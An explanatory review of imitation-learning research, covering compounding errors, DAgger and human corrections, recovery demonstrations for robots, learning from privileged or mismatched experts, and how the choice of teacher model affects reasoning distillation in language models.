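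The researchers used neural networks as experts and gave each learner the same design as its expert, so the learner was able to represent the expert's policy. When they made the task longer, the learner's shortfall did not grow for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings of brackets required a more complicated expert. By contrast, a person steering a robot arm may fold the same shirt in two different ways, and nobody knows whether the robot's network can represent what she does.

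### Movements that never match exactly

Foster and colleagues' argument depends on the learner often taking exactly the same action as the expert. This is possible when the actions are words or button presses, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. No learner will match the expert's angle exactly, so the two will disagree slightly at every step. The result then depends on whether these small differences shrink or grow.

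*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner's errors can grow exponentially even in a system that seems forgiving. The paper assumes that the effect of a small nudge dies away quickly, both when the expert is steering and when nobody is. The expert's policy is deterministic and smooth, meaning that small changes in the situation lead to small changes in the action. Even so, in some tasks, any learner with a smooth policy of the same kind makes a larger error when it acts than it does on the expert's recordings, and the ratio between the two grows exponentially with the length of the task. For instance, an error of a hundredth of a millimetre that grows by a tenth at each step reaches about 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

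The result covers every method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning if the learner cannot try things out. The proof uses two machines that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations alone. Each machine has its own expert, whose corrections keep that machine steady but would make the other unstable. The learner could stay safe on either machine by doing nothing, but then it wouldn't be copying the expert. If it does copy the expert, it may apply the wrong machine's corrections, and each one would make the error larger.

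In a simulation of one such system, every cloned policy eventually did worse than making random movements or none at all, but some did much better than others. Ordinary cloning suffered badly from growing errors. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better. Adding action chunking, in which the policy chooses four or eight movements at a time and carries them out before observing again, improved it further. Roboticists already commonly use both techniques, usually because they can represent several ways of doing a task. Simchowitz and colleagues' results suggest that they also help when the expert has only one way.

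Varied demonstrations can also solve the problem. Simple cloning works if the expert's steering keeps the system steady and her runs cover a wide enough range of nearby situations. An expert who follows exactly the same line every time doesn't provide this variation. If small disturbances can grow when nobody is steering, changing the form of the policy is no longer enough. In the worst case, no method that learns only from recordings of such a system can prevent the learner's errors from growing exponentially.

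These results all concern worst cases. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous movements, and its errors did not grow with the length of the task. The theorem is a good reason to test a cloned robot on long tasks, but it doesn't show that most robots will fail at them.

### Corrections without control

DAgger requires the expert to supply the correct action at each moment, which can be hard for a person to do. When the task is driving, for example, she has to indicate continuously how far she would turn the wheel, even though her steering has no effect on the car.

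In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues studied how well people correct a car's steering in a driving simulator. Participants watched the car drive itself and turned a wheel to show how it should have steered. They began with recorded drives for which the researchers had calculated the best steering. Some people turned the wheel too far or not far enough, and some turned it too early or too late. The researchers trained a program to recognise each person's habits from these drives and adjust their later corrections to compensate. On the recorded drives, this improved new participants' corrections by 38 percent.

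Forty-two people then each taught a car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. Each person used demonstration, DAgger, and DAgger with adjusted answers, in random order. The table shows the car's average final distance from the ball, in the simulator's units.

| How the car learned | Average distance from the ball |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 28.2 |
| DAgger with people's own answers | 24.8 |
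| DAgger with adjusted answers | 20.4 |

The car with adjusted answers also reached the ball 2.1 times as often as the one with unadjusted answers. The adjustment helped most with people who tended to answer late. Even the flawed, unadjusted answers left the car significantly closer to the ball than cloning, which used no corrections.

The errors probably occur because drivers normally judge a turn by watching the car respond. If the car doesn't respond, they can't tell when to stop turning. Schrum and colleagues did not test this explanation, since no group corrected the car while controlling it. They cite earlier research by Laskey and colleagues in which labelling a robot's actions led people to make mistakes and the robot to learn poorly. The remedy Schrum and colleagues propose requires practice tasks with known answers, which may be hard to find outside a simulator.

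### Taking over and going back

In a variant called human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, the person watches the robot work, takes control when it seems about to fail, and hands control back afterwards. The robot trains on what she did while she was in charge. She can see the effect of her movements, unlike someone steering a wheel that does nothing. But she corrects only the mistakes she notices in time.

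In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a person who takes over from a struggling robot often teaches it the wrong thing. If the robot gets a hanger caught in a shirt collar, the person will usually try to finish the job from there. The robot then has one example of a difficult rescue, starting from a situation it may never see again. Hu and colleagues instead ask the person to move the robot back to a familiar position and then do the step properly. The run ends there, because otherwise the robot would be practising the later steps from a position that the person had reached for it.

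Moving back undoes some of the work, so an expert who only wanted to hang the shirt might not do it. This makes it an instructive demonstration, like making one paperclip and one staple in the office game. The person also has to know which positions are familiar to the robot. To help, the researchers overlay the camera picture with a heat map of where the robot's grippers were during the original demonstrations.

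If a task has five steps and a robot succeeds at each one 80 percent of the time, it completes the whole task only 33 percent of the time. If it could always recognise a failure, go back and retry the failed step once, it would complete the task 82 percent of the time. Going back is often easier to learn than the step itself. For example, a robot putting a hanger in a shirt has to get it inside the collar, but to go back it only has to move the hanger to almost anywhere above the shirt.

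Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. Hu and colleagues checked a 1 percent sample of DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.7 percent of the recordings. In a simulated assembly task, people who took over without special instructions produced between 3 and 10 times as much correction as recovery, and the imbalance grew in later rounds. When people were told to go back before correcting, the two amounts were closer to equal.

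The team tested the method on three real tasks for a robot with two arms: hanging a shirt, sealing a container with a lid, and packing a burger in a takeaway box. With 5 hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3 percent of 60 trials. ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier project from another lab, reached 75.0 percent with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations. With only 60 trials, the success rates are too close to tell apart, so the method's advantage is that it used less data. But the two projects used different robots and policies, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the reduction in data came from the recoveries.

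Hu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on their own robot, using the same number of video frames collected by people for each method. For hanging the shirt, learning from recoveries and corrections was at least twice as efficient as learning from complete demonstrations. They made this comparison on only one real task because collecting so many demonstrations was expensive. The method also did better than ordinary takeovers.

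However, equal numbers of frames can take different amounts of effort to collect. If the robot completes a run without help, the whole run goes into the training data but adds nothing to the human total, even though someone has to be ready to take over. Collecting complete demonstrations involves no such waiting, so the saving in working hours could be smaller than the saving in frames.

Hu and colleagues also found that policies from later rounds of training made more recoveries in their successful runs and succeeded more often. They compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. But the later policies had also trained on more data, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra recoveries caused the improvement. In the simulated task, the method's successful runs were longer than those of the other methods, which is a disadvantage if someone is waiting for the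 result.

### Learning from practice

A person who takes over from a robot can prevent a disaster but can't easily make a competent robot faster. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in π*0.6 that taking over disrupts the robot's work and that even experts do it inconsistently. In contrast to the theory behind DAgger, they don't expect corrections alone to fix everything, so their team at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combines corrections with practice.

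The robot first learns a policy from demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure and takes over during some of them to correct the robot. A second neural network learns to predict how much longer the robot will need to finish the task from any situation, with failure counting as a very long time. The system then labels each action "positive" if it turned out well enough compared with this prediction, and "negative" otherwise. It labels all human corrections "positive". The policy trains on every action together with its label, and afterwards the robot can set the label to "positive" to get only actions of that kind.

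This lets the robot learn from a clumsy attempt without copying it. A person only has to judge the result, whereas DAgger would need an expert to give the right action at each point. The robot can also become faster than the people who demonstrated the task, which a policy that only copies them can't be expected to do.

The table shows the tasks for which Amin and colleagues report the amount of practice. Each had two rounds.

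| Task | Practice in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | 50% more items folded per hour |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

The robot also learned to make espresso and to fold a wider range of clothes. In both tasks, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90 percent on all the main tasks except folding the wider range of clothes. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

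This is strong evidence that practice improves a robot that already knows the basics, but weaker evidence about how people should spend their time. Amin and colleagues compared the robot before and after practice, but not with one whose operators had spent the same hours recording more demonstrations. Practice also took people's time, because they had to judge the attempts and reset the task. The two T-shirt tasks show that a robot can improve without corrections, but the box task used data both with and without them, so it doesn't show how much the corrections added.

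When two other reinforcement learning methods were applied to the same practice data that produced the final policy, the robot folded far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour. Collecting the robot's attempts was therefore not enough without a good way to learn from them.

Both projects also used ordinary demonstrations. Hu and colleagues' robot began with a round of demonstrations, and Physical Intelligence's had trained on tens of thousands of hours of them, from many robots and tasks, before it started practising. To find out when more demonstrations stop being worthwhile, a lab would have to compare demonstrating, correcting and supervising practice using the same number of operator hours for each, including time spent watching.

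## When the learner cannot do what the expert does

Correcting a robot's mistakes helps only if the robot can follow the corrections. Suppose a game has four doors. The first always gives 1 point. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points each, and their order changes at random every round. An expert who knows the order opens the 2-point door every time, but the learner can't tell which door that is.

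Over many rounds, the expert opens each of the three risky doors about equally often and never opens the safe one. A learner that copies this behavior chooses among the three at random and averages −0.67 points a round, although the safe door would have given it 1. The expert made no mistakes, and recording more rounds would not change the result.

This is a simplified version of Poisoned Doors, a game from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021). The paper uses it to introduce the imitation gap, the difference between an expert's policy and the policy a learner gets by copying it. With $N$ doors, copying earns an average of $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, which is the same −0.67 for four doors and approaches −2 as $N$ grows.

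In the original game, the safe door opens only with a fixed code, which the learner has to find by trial and error, and a wrong code earns no reward. This makes the obvious remedy, copying the expert first and then improving through practice, worse than practising without the expert from the start. A learner that has copied the expert never tries the lock, so it has to unlearn what it copied and then find the code by chance.

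### Copying an average

Let $o$ be what the learner observes. Several states $s$ can look the same to the learner, and the expert may act differently in each. Weihs and colleagues prove that a learner which copies as well as it can ends up with the average of these actions:

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^E(a \mid s) \;\big|\; o\big] .$$

The average is harmless if the expert would do the same thing in all of these states. But it cannot include an action the expert wouldn't take in any of them, such as opening the safe door or looking for more information.

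The second example is a corridor that runs 10 steps in each direction from the start, with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks there in 10 steps. A learner that can see only one step ahead should walk until it sees one end, then turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. But the expert goes left half the time and right half the time, and never turns back. A learner that copies the expert therefore moves left or right at random at each step until it sees an end, and needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal.

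DAgger doesn't solve this problem because, as *RAIL* (2026) points out, the expert still bases its corrections on facts the learner doesn't have. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of training on two small games. In both, the player loses 2 points per move and 100 for hitting a hazard, and gains 20 for reaching the goal. In Frozen Lake, only the expert can see where the ice is weak, so the learner should walk around the lake. In Tiger Door, the learner should detour to press a button that reveals where the goal is. The table shows the average points in these games and in the four-door game.

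| Game | Expert | Learner that copies the expert | Best the learner could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors | 2 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

The learner walked straight across the ice in the first game and ignored the button in the second. The expert does not need the button, so no number of expert demonstrations would show a learner why to press it.

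Engineers use privileged experts anyway because a program learns much faster from a short list of exact positions than from camera images. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to train an expert on a simulator's internal state, or on sensors too expensive for the finished robot, and then train a second policy to imitate it. If the expert is given a cup's coordinates and the learner's camera shows the cup, the learner can work out what it needs from the image. Imitation becomes a problem only when the best action depends on a fact that the learner's observations don't reveal. The same problem can arise when a language model that has been given the answer writes a solution for a copy of itself that has not.

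Warrington and colleagues prove that copying leads to the best policy available to the learner if the learner can match the expert's actions exactly in the situations it reaches. They also show that if it falls even slightly short, there is, in the worst case, no limit to how badly it may do. They consider an exact match unlikely in practice.

The clearest evidence that an expert that knows less can teach better comes from a two-dimensional version of the corridor, with the goal in one of four corners. Weihs and colleagues varied how far the expert and the learner could see, and trained 25 learners for each combination they tested. Learners did almost as well as possible when the expert could see no further than they could, and much worse when it could see even a little further. An expert that sees no further than the learner has to search for the goal, so it demonstrates how to search. But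 the largest differences in sight did not always produce the worst learners.

### When the expert has a different body

An expert may also have abilities that the learner lacks. A robot arm with seven joints can reach around an obstacle in ways that an arm with three joints can't, no matter how much data the three-joint arm has on the other's movements.

Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, give each demonstration two scores. The first measures how closely the learner's body can reproduce the demonstration in a simulator. A program chooses the actions, having learned from the learner's own random movements which action leads from one position to the next. The second score compares the demonstration's reward with the best reward achieved from the same starting point, so that a demonstration doesn't score higher just because it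 started close to the goal. The learner trains mostly on demonstrations that score well on both. This produced better policies than the methods they compared it with, in four simulations and on a real robot that had to avoid an obstacle. But the method can only choose among existing recordings, so it wouldn't help much if the learner were an arm with three joints and every recording showed a movement that needs seven.

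Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, proposes changing the demonstrations instead. It starts from an inverse reinforcement learning method by Abbeel and Ng, in which one program learns to distinguish the person's behaviour from the machine's, while the machine learns to behave in ways that the program classifies as the person's. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, but the machine can't learn how to. The program may learn to classify any player who collects a star as human. The machine then keeps trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score by other means.

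Christiano suggests that the person find out what distinguishes her from the machine, then score as highly as she can while passing for it. Here she would stop collecting stars. The first program then looks for another difference, and they repeat the process. In the four-door game, a perfect record would reveal that she is not the machine. Her best option without one would be to open the safe door, which is the demonstration the learner needs.

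The post reports no experiments. Christiano expects the general problem to be much harder than avoiding stars, since a person may not be able to move the way a machine does. He suggests letting the person steer a machine-controlled character with instructions such as "move to this point". He also thinks researchers already do something similar informally when they choose tasks and methods that current systems can imitate.

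### Whether the strongest player gives the best examples

The learners in these examples each lack something specific, but an expert's play may also be less useful to a learner simply because the learner is much less skilled. Seita, Chan and colleagues (2019) tested this on nine Atari games in *ZPD Teaching Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*. ZPD stands for "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for tasks that a learner can manage only with help.

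They trained one program on each game and saved 23 copies as it improved, from near-beginner to its final level. New learners then practised the game by reinforcement learning, with half of their training data from their own play and half from a saved copy. Some learners always used the highest-scoring copy. Others used a copy at about their own level, or one a fixed number of copies further on, and moved to better copies as they improved. The table shows the number of games in which each choice led to the highest score.

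| Demonstrator | Best average score | Best score over the last 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The highest-scoring copy | 0 | 1 |
| A random copy better than the learner | 2 | 3 |
| A copy at the learner's level | 0 | 1 |
| 2 copies ahead | 0 | 0 |
| 5 copies ahead | 3 | 3 |
| 10 copies ahead | 4 | 1 |

The highest-scoring copy came first only in Pong, where almost all the choices worked equally well. In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, the trained programs often got stuck hitting the ball in the same pattern with only a few bricks left. A beginner rarely gets that far, so recordings of this play may have taught it little.

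This evidence is early, with only two training runs for each choice and a count of wins that doesn't show how large the differences were. There is also another explanation for it. Learners that always used the best copy trained on a single set of its recordings, while most of the others moved on to new recordings as they improved. The good results from randomly chosen copies suggest that variety may matter more than a close match in skill, and Seita and colleagues suspect that learners overfitted to the best copy. Research on language models has raised a similar question about skill, under the name "capacity gap".

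Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, looked for good advisers among 100 simulated robots that had taught themselves to wipe a table. Each robot had to move a cup out of the way and could finish by a shorter or longer route. Some robots nearly always took the shorter route and earned an average of 0.11 points per attempt during training. Others, which Cruz and colleagues call polymaths, used both routes about equally, and the representative polymath averaged slightly below zero.

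A trained robot then advised a beginner, suggesting the beginner's next action about a quarter of the time by default. Beginners advised by a polymath earned more reward, learned faster and behaved more consistently than those advised by a specialist, even though the specialist had the better record. The specialist had never encountered some of the situations on the longer route, so its estimates of what to do there were still the random numbers it started with, and a beginner that took that route could get useless advice.

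The polymath was not necessarily less skilled by the end, because its average covers all of its training, including the period when exploring lowered its score. The task also has only 53 situations. The result suggests that an adviser needs experience of the situations in which the learner will ask for advice, which a high score doesn't guarantee.

### Copying only where copying is possible

If a learner can measure its own reward, it doesn't have to copy the expert everywhere. Weihs and colleagues developed ADVISOR, which decides situation by situation how much to copy. A second policy, the auxiliary, receives the same observations as the learner and trains only to copy the expert. Let $d(s)$ be the difference between the expert's action probabilities and the auxiliary's. The weight on copying is

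$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)} ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls, and the learner minimises

$$w(s) \times \text{copying error} \;+\; \big(1-w(s)\big) \times \text{reinforcement learning loss} .$$

In the four-door game, the auxiliary can at best give each risky door a probability of one third. This differs greatly from what the expert does, so the learner relies mostly on reward when it chooses a door. Where the auxiliary can predict the expert perfectly, $w(s)$ is 1 and the learner only copies the expert.

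Weihs and colleagues compared 15 training methods on 13 tasks. The table shows results for three of the tasks. Poisoned Doors is scored in points, and the other two, set in realistic simulated buildings, are scored by success rate.

| Task | Reward only | Copying only | Both, without ADVISOR | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Reaching a given point | 79.0% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
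| Finding a kind of object | 31.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

Training on reward alone scored zero, which is what a learner gets if it avoids the risky doors but never finds the code. In the object task, reward alone ended slightly ahead of ADVISOR. But after a tenth of the training, ADVISOR had a success rate of 22.7 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for reward alone, so the expert sped up learning without raising the final success rate.

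ADVISOR works with a fixed expert, but it needs a reward, practice in the environment and the extra policy. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) notes that the weights are not much use until the extra policy is properly trained. Weihs and colleagues tested the method mainly on navigation, where a program can quickly calculate the expert's shortest path.

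The weights also have a weakness, because they measure only whether the learner can copy an action, not whether it should. Suppose the expert in Frozen Lake always steps onto the ice and only then avoids the weak patch. The auxiliary can predict that first step perfectly, so the learner copies it, even though a learner that can't see the weak ice should go around.

### Coaching towards the expert

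A coach can also show the learner something easier than the expert's action and raise the standard gradually. In He, Daumé and Eisner's *Imitation Learning by Coaching* (2012), training follows DAgger, except that the learner copies a "hope action" in each situation:

$$\tilde a(s) = \arg\max_a \; \lambda_i\, \text{score}_i(s,a) - L(s,a) .$$

Here $L(s,a)$ is the loss for action $a$, and $\text{score}_i(s,a)$ is how highly the learner rates that action in round $i$. The coach lowers $\lambda_i$ from round to round, and when $\lambda_i$ reaches zero, the coach shows the expert's action.

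For example, suppose the expert's action has a loss of 0 and the learner gives it a score of 0.1, while a slightly worse action has a loss of 0.2 and a score of 0.6. At $\lambda = 1$, the coach recommends the second action, because its score minus its loss is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the expert's action. If the scores stay the same, the coach recommends the expert's action once $\lambda$ falls below 0.4.

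He and colleagues tested coaching on a problem similar to ordering medical tests. A program has to classify radar signals, handwritten digits or parts of images, and is penalized for each measurement it uses. The expert already knows the right answer, so it can pick the one measurement that confirms it with little penalty. The learner doesn't know the answer, so it can't tell which measurement to pick. In almost all settings, coaching gave higher accuracy with a lower total penalty than DAgger, and its results improved more steadily from round to round. The learner still did much worse than the expert.

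Coaching takes a few more rounds of training, and someone has to calculate the cost of every action. It also can't show the learner an option that neither the expert nor the learner would choose. In the four-door game, the first round uses only the expert's actions, after which the learner gives the safe door no weight. The coach calculates costs with the expert's knowledge, so it keeps recommending the good door. Coaching is therefore better suited to a learner that finds the expert's actions too difficult than to one that lacks the information the expert acts on.

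### Changing the expert

If the expert is itself a program in training, an engineer can change what it learns to do. Warrington and colleagues train the expert to maximise the reward of the learner that copies it. In the notation of the first section, this expert is no longer maximising $J(d)$ but $J(A(d))$, which makes it a teacher. Their method, A2D, repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts, using only its own observations.
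2. The learner trains to copy what the expert would have done in those situations.
3. The expert adjusts its policy in the direction that would earn a learner copying it more reward.

In the four-door game, such an expert should learn to open the safe door, because a learner that copies this earns 1 point instead of losing 0.67. In both Frozen Lake and Tiger Door, A2D reliably found the best policy available to the learner over 20 training runs. It needed about as much practice as a program that could see everything. Reinforcement learning from the learner's own images found no good policy in that time. However, A2D has to train the expert and learner together from the start, so the expert can't be a human or a finished program.

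Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, also train the two together, but their expert still tries to do the task well itself. It maximises the expected total of

$$r(s,a) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{expert}}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_{\text{learner}}(\cdot \mid s)\big) ,$$

where $r$ is the reward and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from the expert's. The expert therefore tends to avoid situations where the learner can't follow it. Training also pulls the expert's own actions towards the learner's. To save the time needed to generate camera images at every step, a third network predicts what the learner would do from the expert's information, and the program generates images for only a sample of situations.

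In the four-door game, the size of the penalty determines which door the expert should open. Opening the good door earns the expert 2 points, minus a penalty of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ because the learner chooses that door only a third of the time. The remaining 0.90 is slightly less than the 1 point from the safe door, which the learner can copy perfectly, so the expert should switch to the safe door. If the penalty counted half as much, the expert would stay with the good door and the learner would keep losing points.

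In a test like Frozen Lake, only the expert could see the safe path through a maze of lava. The expert learned to walk around the maze instead, and the learner did the same and reached the goal in every test run. The other two tests were more realistic. In one, a simulated drone flew between pillars. The expert knew the distance to every pillar, while the learner had only a forward-facing camera. With the penalty, the expert learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, even though only the learner needed the camera. In the other, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, and the expert learned to keep the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle.

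The drone's learner succeeded in 46 percent of flights, compared with 8 percent for DAgger and 5 percent for cloning, although every expert succeeded in over 98 percent. Most of this improvement came from having the expert and learner share the last part of their networks, which Messikommer and colleagues found was enough to reach 38 percent. The success rate was 8 points higher when they also changed the expert, but that is an average over three training runs whose results varied by about as much.

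The benefit looks larger for the drawer. The results table lists a success rate of 88 percent with the changed expert and 61 percent with only the shared network, over five training runs. However, the paper's discussion gives the method's best result as 77 percent, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Adapting did not hurt the expert, which opened the drawer every time with or without the penalty. It earned more reward with the penalty, possibly because it learned to grasp the handle cleanly instead of making several attempts.

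### Using the extra information to judge instead

*RAIL* later compared the earlier methods and found that student-informed training was the strongest overall. But on two of the tasks, Corners and TunnelVision, a learner that practised without an expert did better than all of these methods. An engineer who compares only imitation methods could easily miss that the expert is making the learner worse. *RAIL*'s own method, which also trains experts that a learner can imitate, did best on all the tasks.

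Privileged information can also help without an expert to copy. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), the robot chooses its actions from camera images, while a second network, which estimates how good those actions are, sees the simulator's exact state. Only the first network is needed after training, so the robot can act without knowing the exact state. A robot that used DAgger to copy an expert with full information learned much faster at first than one trained this way, but levelled off at a lower score. The comparison left out the time spent training the expert, so it overstated DAgger's early lead.

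## Whether stronger language models are better teachers

A student model is usually given the same question as its teacher, so it rarely has to copy an answer that depends on a fact missing from its input. But it may still be unable to follow the teacher's reasoning. In Seita and colleagues' Atari experiments, the highest-scoring demonstrator was rarely the most useful one. If language models behave the same way, a lab that pays for traces from the strongest model may get a worse student than a cheaper teacher would have produced.

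### How a solution becomes training text

An engineer makes the training text by giving the teacher a set of problems and saving its responses, each normally a reasoning trace followed by an answer. If she knows the correct answers, she can discard the traces that end in a wrong one. The student then learns to reproduce the saved text by behavioural cloning, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token counts equally in training, whether it belongs to the step that solves the problem or to a passing remark.

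The student could instead learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which carry more information than the text alone. But companies often keep those probabilities private, and different families of models split text into different tokens. Most work on distilling reasoning therefore uses only the text, as Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*.

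### Eleven teachers and five students

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teacher models solve the same 5,000 maths problems three times each. They trained five student models on each teacher's reasoning traces separately, giving 55 teacher-student pairs. The students were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to follow instructions. The researchers then gave the students four maths tests, three of them from competitions, and averaged the results over the three sets of traces.

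The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for eight of the teachers and three of the students. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
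| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 30.6 |

The best-scoring teacher, Qwen-3-30B-Thinking, did not produce the best result for any of the five students. Qwen-2.5-3B, the smallest student, scored 29.6 after training on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 34.2 after training on traces from Qwen-3-8B, even though Qwen-3-8B itself scores almost nine points lower than DeepSeek-R1. Across all teacher-student pairs, the teacher's own score predicted the student's score poorly, and the teacher's size did not predict it.

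A teacher's own ability still matters somewhat. All five students did worst with Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, the second-weakest teacher. They also did much worse with Magistral-Small, the weakest, than with their best teacher. But all five did even worse with GPT-OSS-120B than with Magistral-Small, although GPT-OSS-120B's own score was 17 points higher. Its traces are unusually terse, and they worked poorly for students of every size.

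A capacity gap would instead make a strong teacher work well for large students and poorly for small ones. DeepSeek-R1 partly fits this pattern, trailing the best teacher by 0.3 points for the largest student and 4.6 points for the smallest. The LLaMA student is an exception, because it had the lowest final scores of the five students but did almost as well with DeepSeek-R1 as with any other teacher.

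The choice of models makes these results harder to interpret. Four of the students and five of the teachers belong to the Qwen family, and the best teacher for every student was a Qwen model. Students may learn most easily from models in their own family, or Qwen models may write traces that are good for most students. The LLaMA student fits the second explanation better, since its best teacher was also a Qwen model and it scored only 23.7 with Nemotron-Super, the one teacher built on a LLaMA model. But one student from outside the Qwen family is too few to settle which explanation is right.

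### Unlikely, but near the top of the list

Training a student on every candidate teacher takes a lot of compute, so Yang and colleagues looked for a way to predict the result. Some earlier methods chose the traces that the student already found most likely. The student can always follow these traces, but it may learn little from them.

Their own measure combines two quantities for each token $y_t$ of the trace. Surprisal is $s_t = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$, where $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives the token after the problem $x$ and the earlier tokens. Training tries to reduce this same penalty, so a token with almost no surprisal changes the student very little. Rank, $r_t$, is the token's place in the student's list of possible next tokens, with the most likely token at 1. The rank-surprisal ratio of a trace is

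$$\frac{\sum_t \min(r_t, 100)}{\sum_t s_t} ,$$

and a lower ratio should mean a better trace. The cap of 100 stops a few very strange tokens from dominating the total.

The following invented examples show how the ratio behaves for single tokens.

| Place in the student's list | Probability | Surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90% | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| 3rd | 5% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 500th | 0.01% | 9.2 | 10.9 |

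The student would have written the first token anyway. The last token is so unfamiliar that imitating it means learning a way of writing almost from nothing. The middle token is unlikely, so the student can learn from it, but it is also one of the student's best alternatives. Yang and colleagues think of a model as having one dominant way of continuing a text and several rarer ones learned from its training data. In this view, a useful trace strengthens one of the rarer ones.

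Their examples from real traces fit this pattern. GPT-OSS-20B wrote "Check no extra trick", and the student, Qwen-2.5-7B, ranked "trick" 1,414th among possible next tokens. Nemotron-Super wrote "But the problem doesn't mention the height of", and almost every token was the student's top prediction. Traces from QwQ-32B, one of the best teachers, fell between these two.

To test the ratio, the researchers ranked the teachers by it and compared that order with the order by student score. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical. The average correlation over the five students was 0.86 for the ratio, compared with 0.59 for rank alone, 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.23 for the teacher's own score.

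This correlation is strong, but the ratio seems mostly to detect traces that are good for all of these students, and to a lesser extent how well traces fit a particular student. When Yang and colleagues calculated the ratio with Qwen-3-14B's probabilities for all five students, instead of each student's own, the correlation only fell to 0.79. The result also depends on the cap, since the correlation was 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap. Each correlation covers only 11 teachers, and all the traces were about maths.

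The researchers also used the ratio to choose a teacher from a pool of six, based on only 200 traces from each. For all five students, the scores reported for the chosen teacher match those of Qwen-3-30B-Thinking, which was the best choice for three students and close to the best for the other two. But Qwen-3-30B-Thinking was also the highest-scoring teacher in the pool, so picking the strongest model would have worked equally well.

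The ratio was more useful for choosing individual traces. Each problem had 33 traces, three from each teacher, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest ratio. Students trained on these 5,000 traces averaged 51.3, compared with 44.0 when the traces were chosen at random, and four of the five students did better than with any single teacher. Also requiring traces to reach a correct answer didn't help, even though about a fifth of those chosen for one student failed to do so.

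Training on 55,000 traces, one from each teacher for each problem, gave a slightly higher average of 52.5. Nearly all of the difference came from the LLaMA student, which rose from 28.5 to 41.5, far above its score with any single teacher. The two Qwen-3 students did better with the selected traces. This suggests that for a student with little experience of reasoning, the number of traces can matter more than which teacher wrote them, even when the worst teacher's traces are included.

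### Finishing the teacher's solution

The ratio measures how familiar a trace looks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, test more directly whether a student can use it. They show the student the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of a correct solution and let it write the rest, four times for each length. The trace's prefix recovery for that student is the share of these 12 attempts that end in a correct answer.

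With the same 1,000 traces, average recovery was 71.0 percent for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5 percent for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9 percent for one with 4 billion. Most of the improvement came from solutions that the smallest student had trouble finishing, where recovery rose from 48 percent for the smallest student to 85 percent for the largest. On solutions that the smallest student could finish, recovery rose from 94 to 99 percent.

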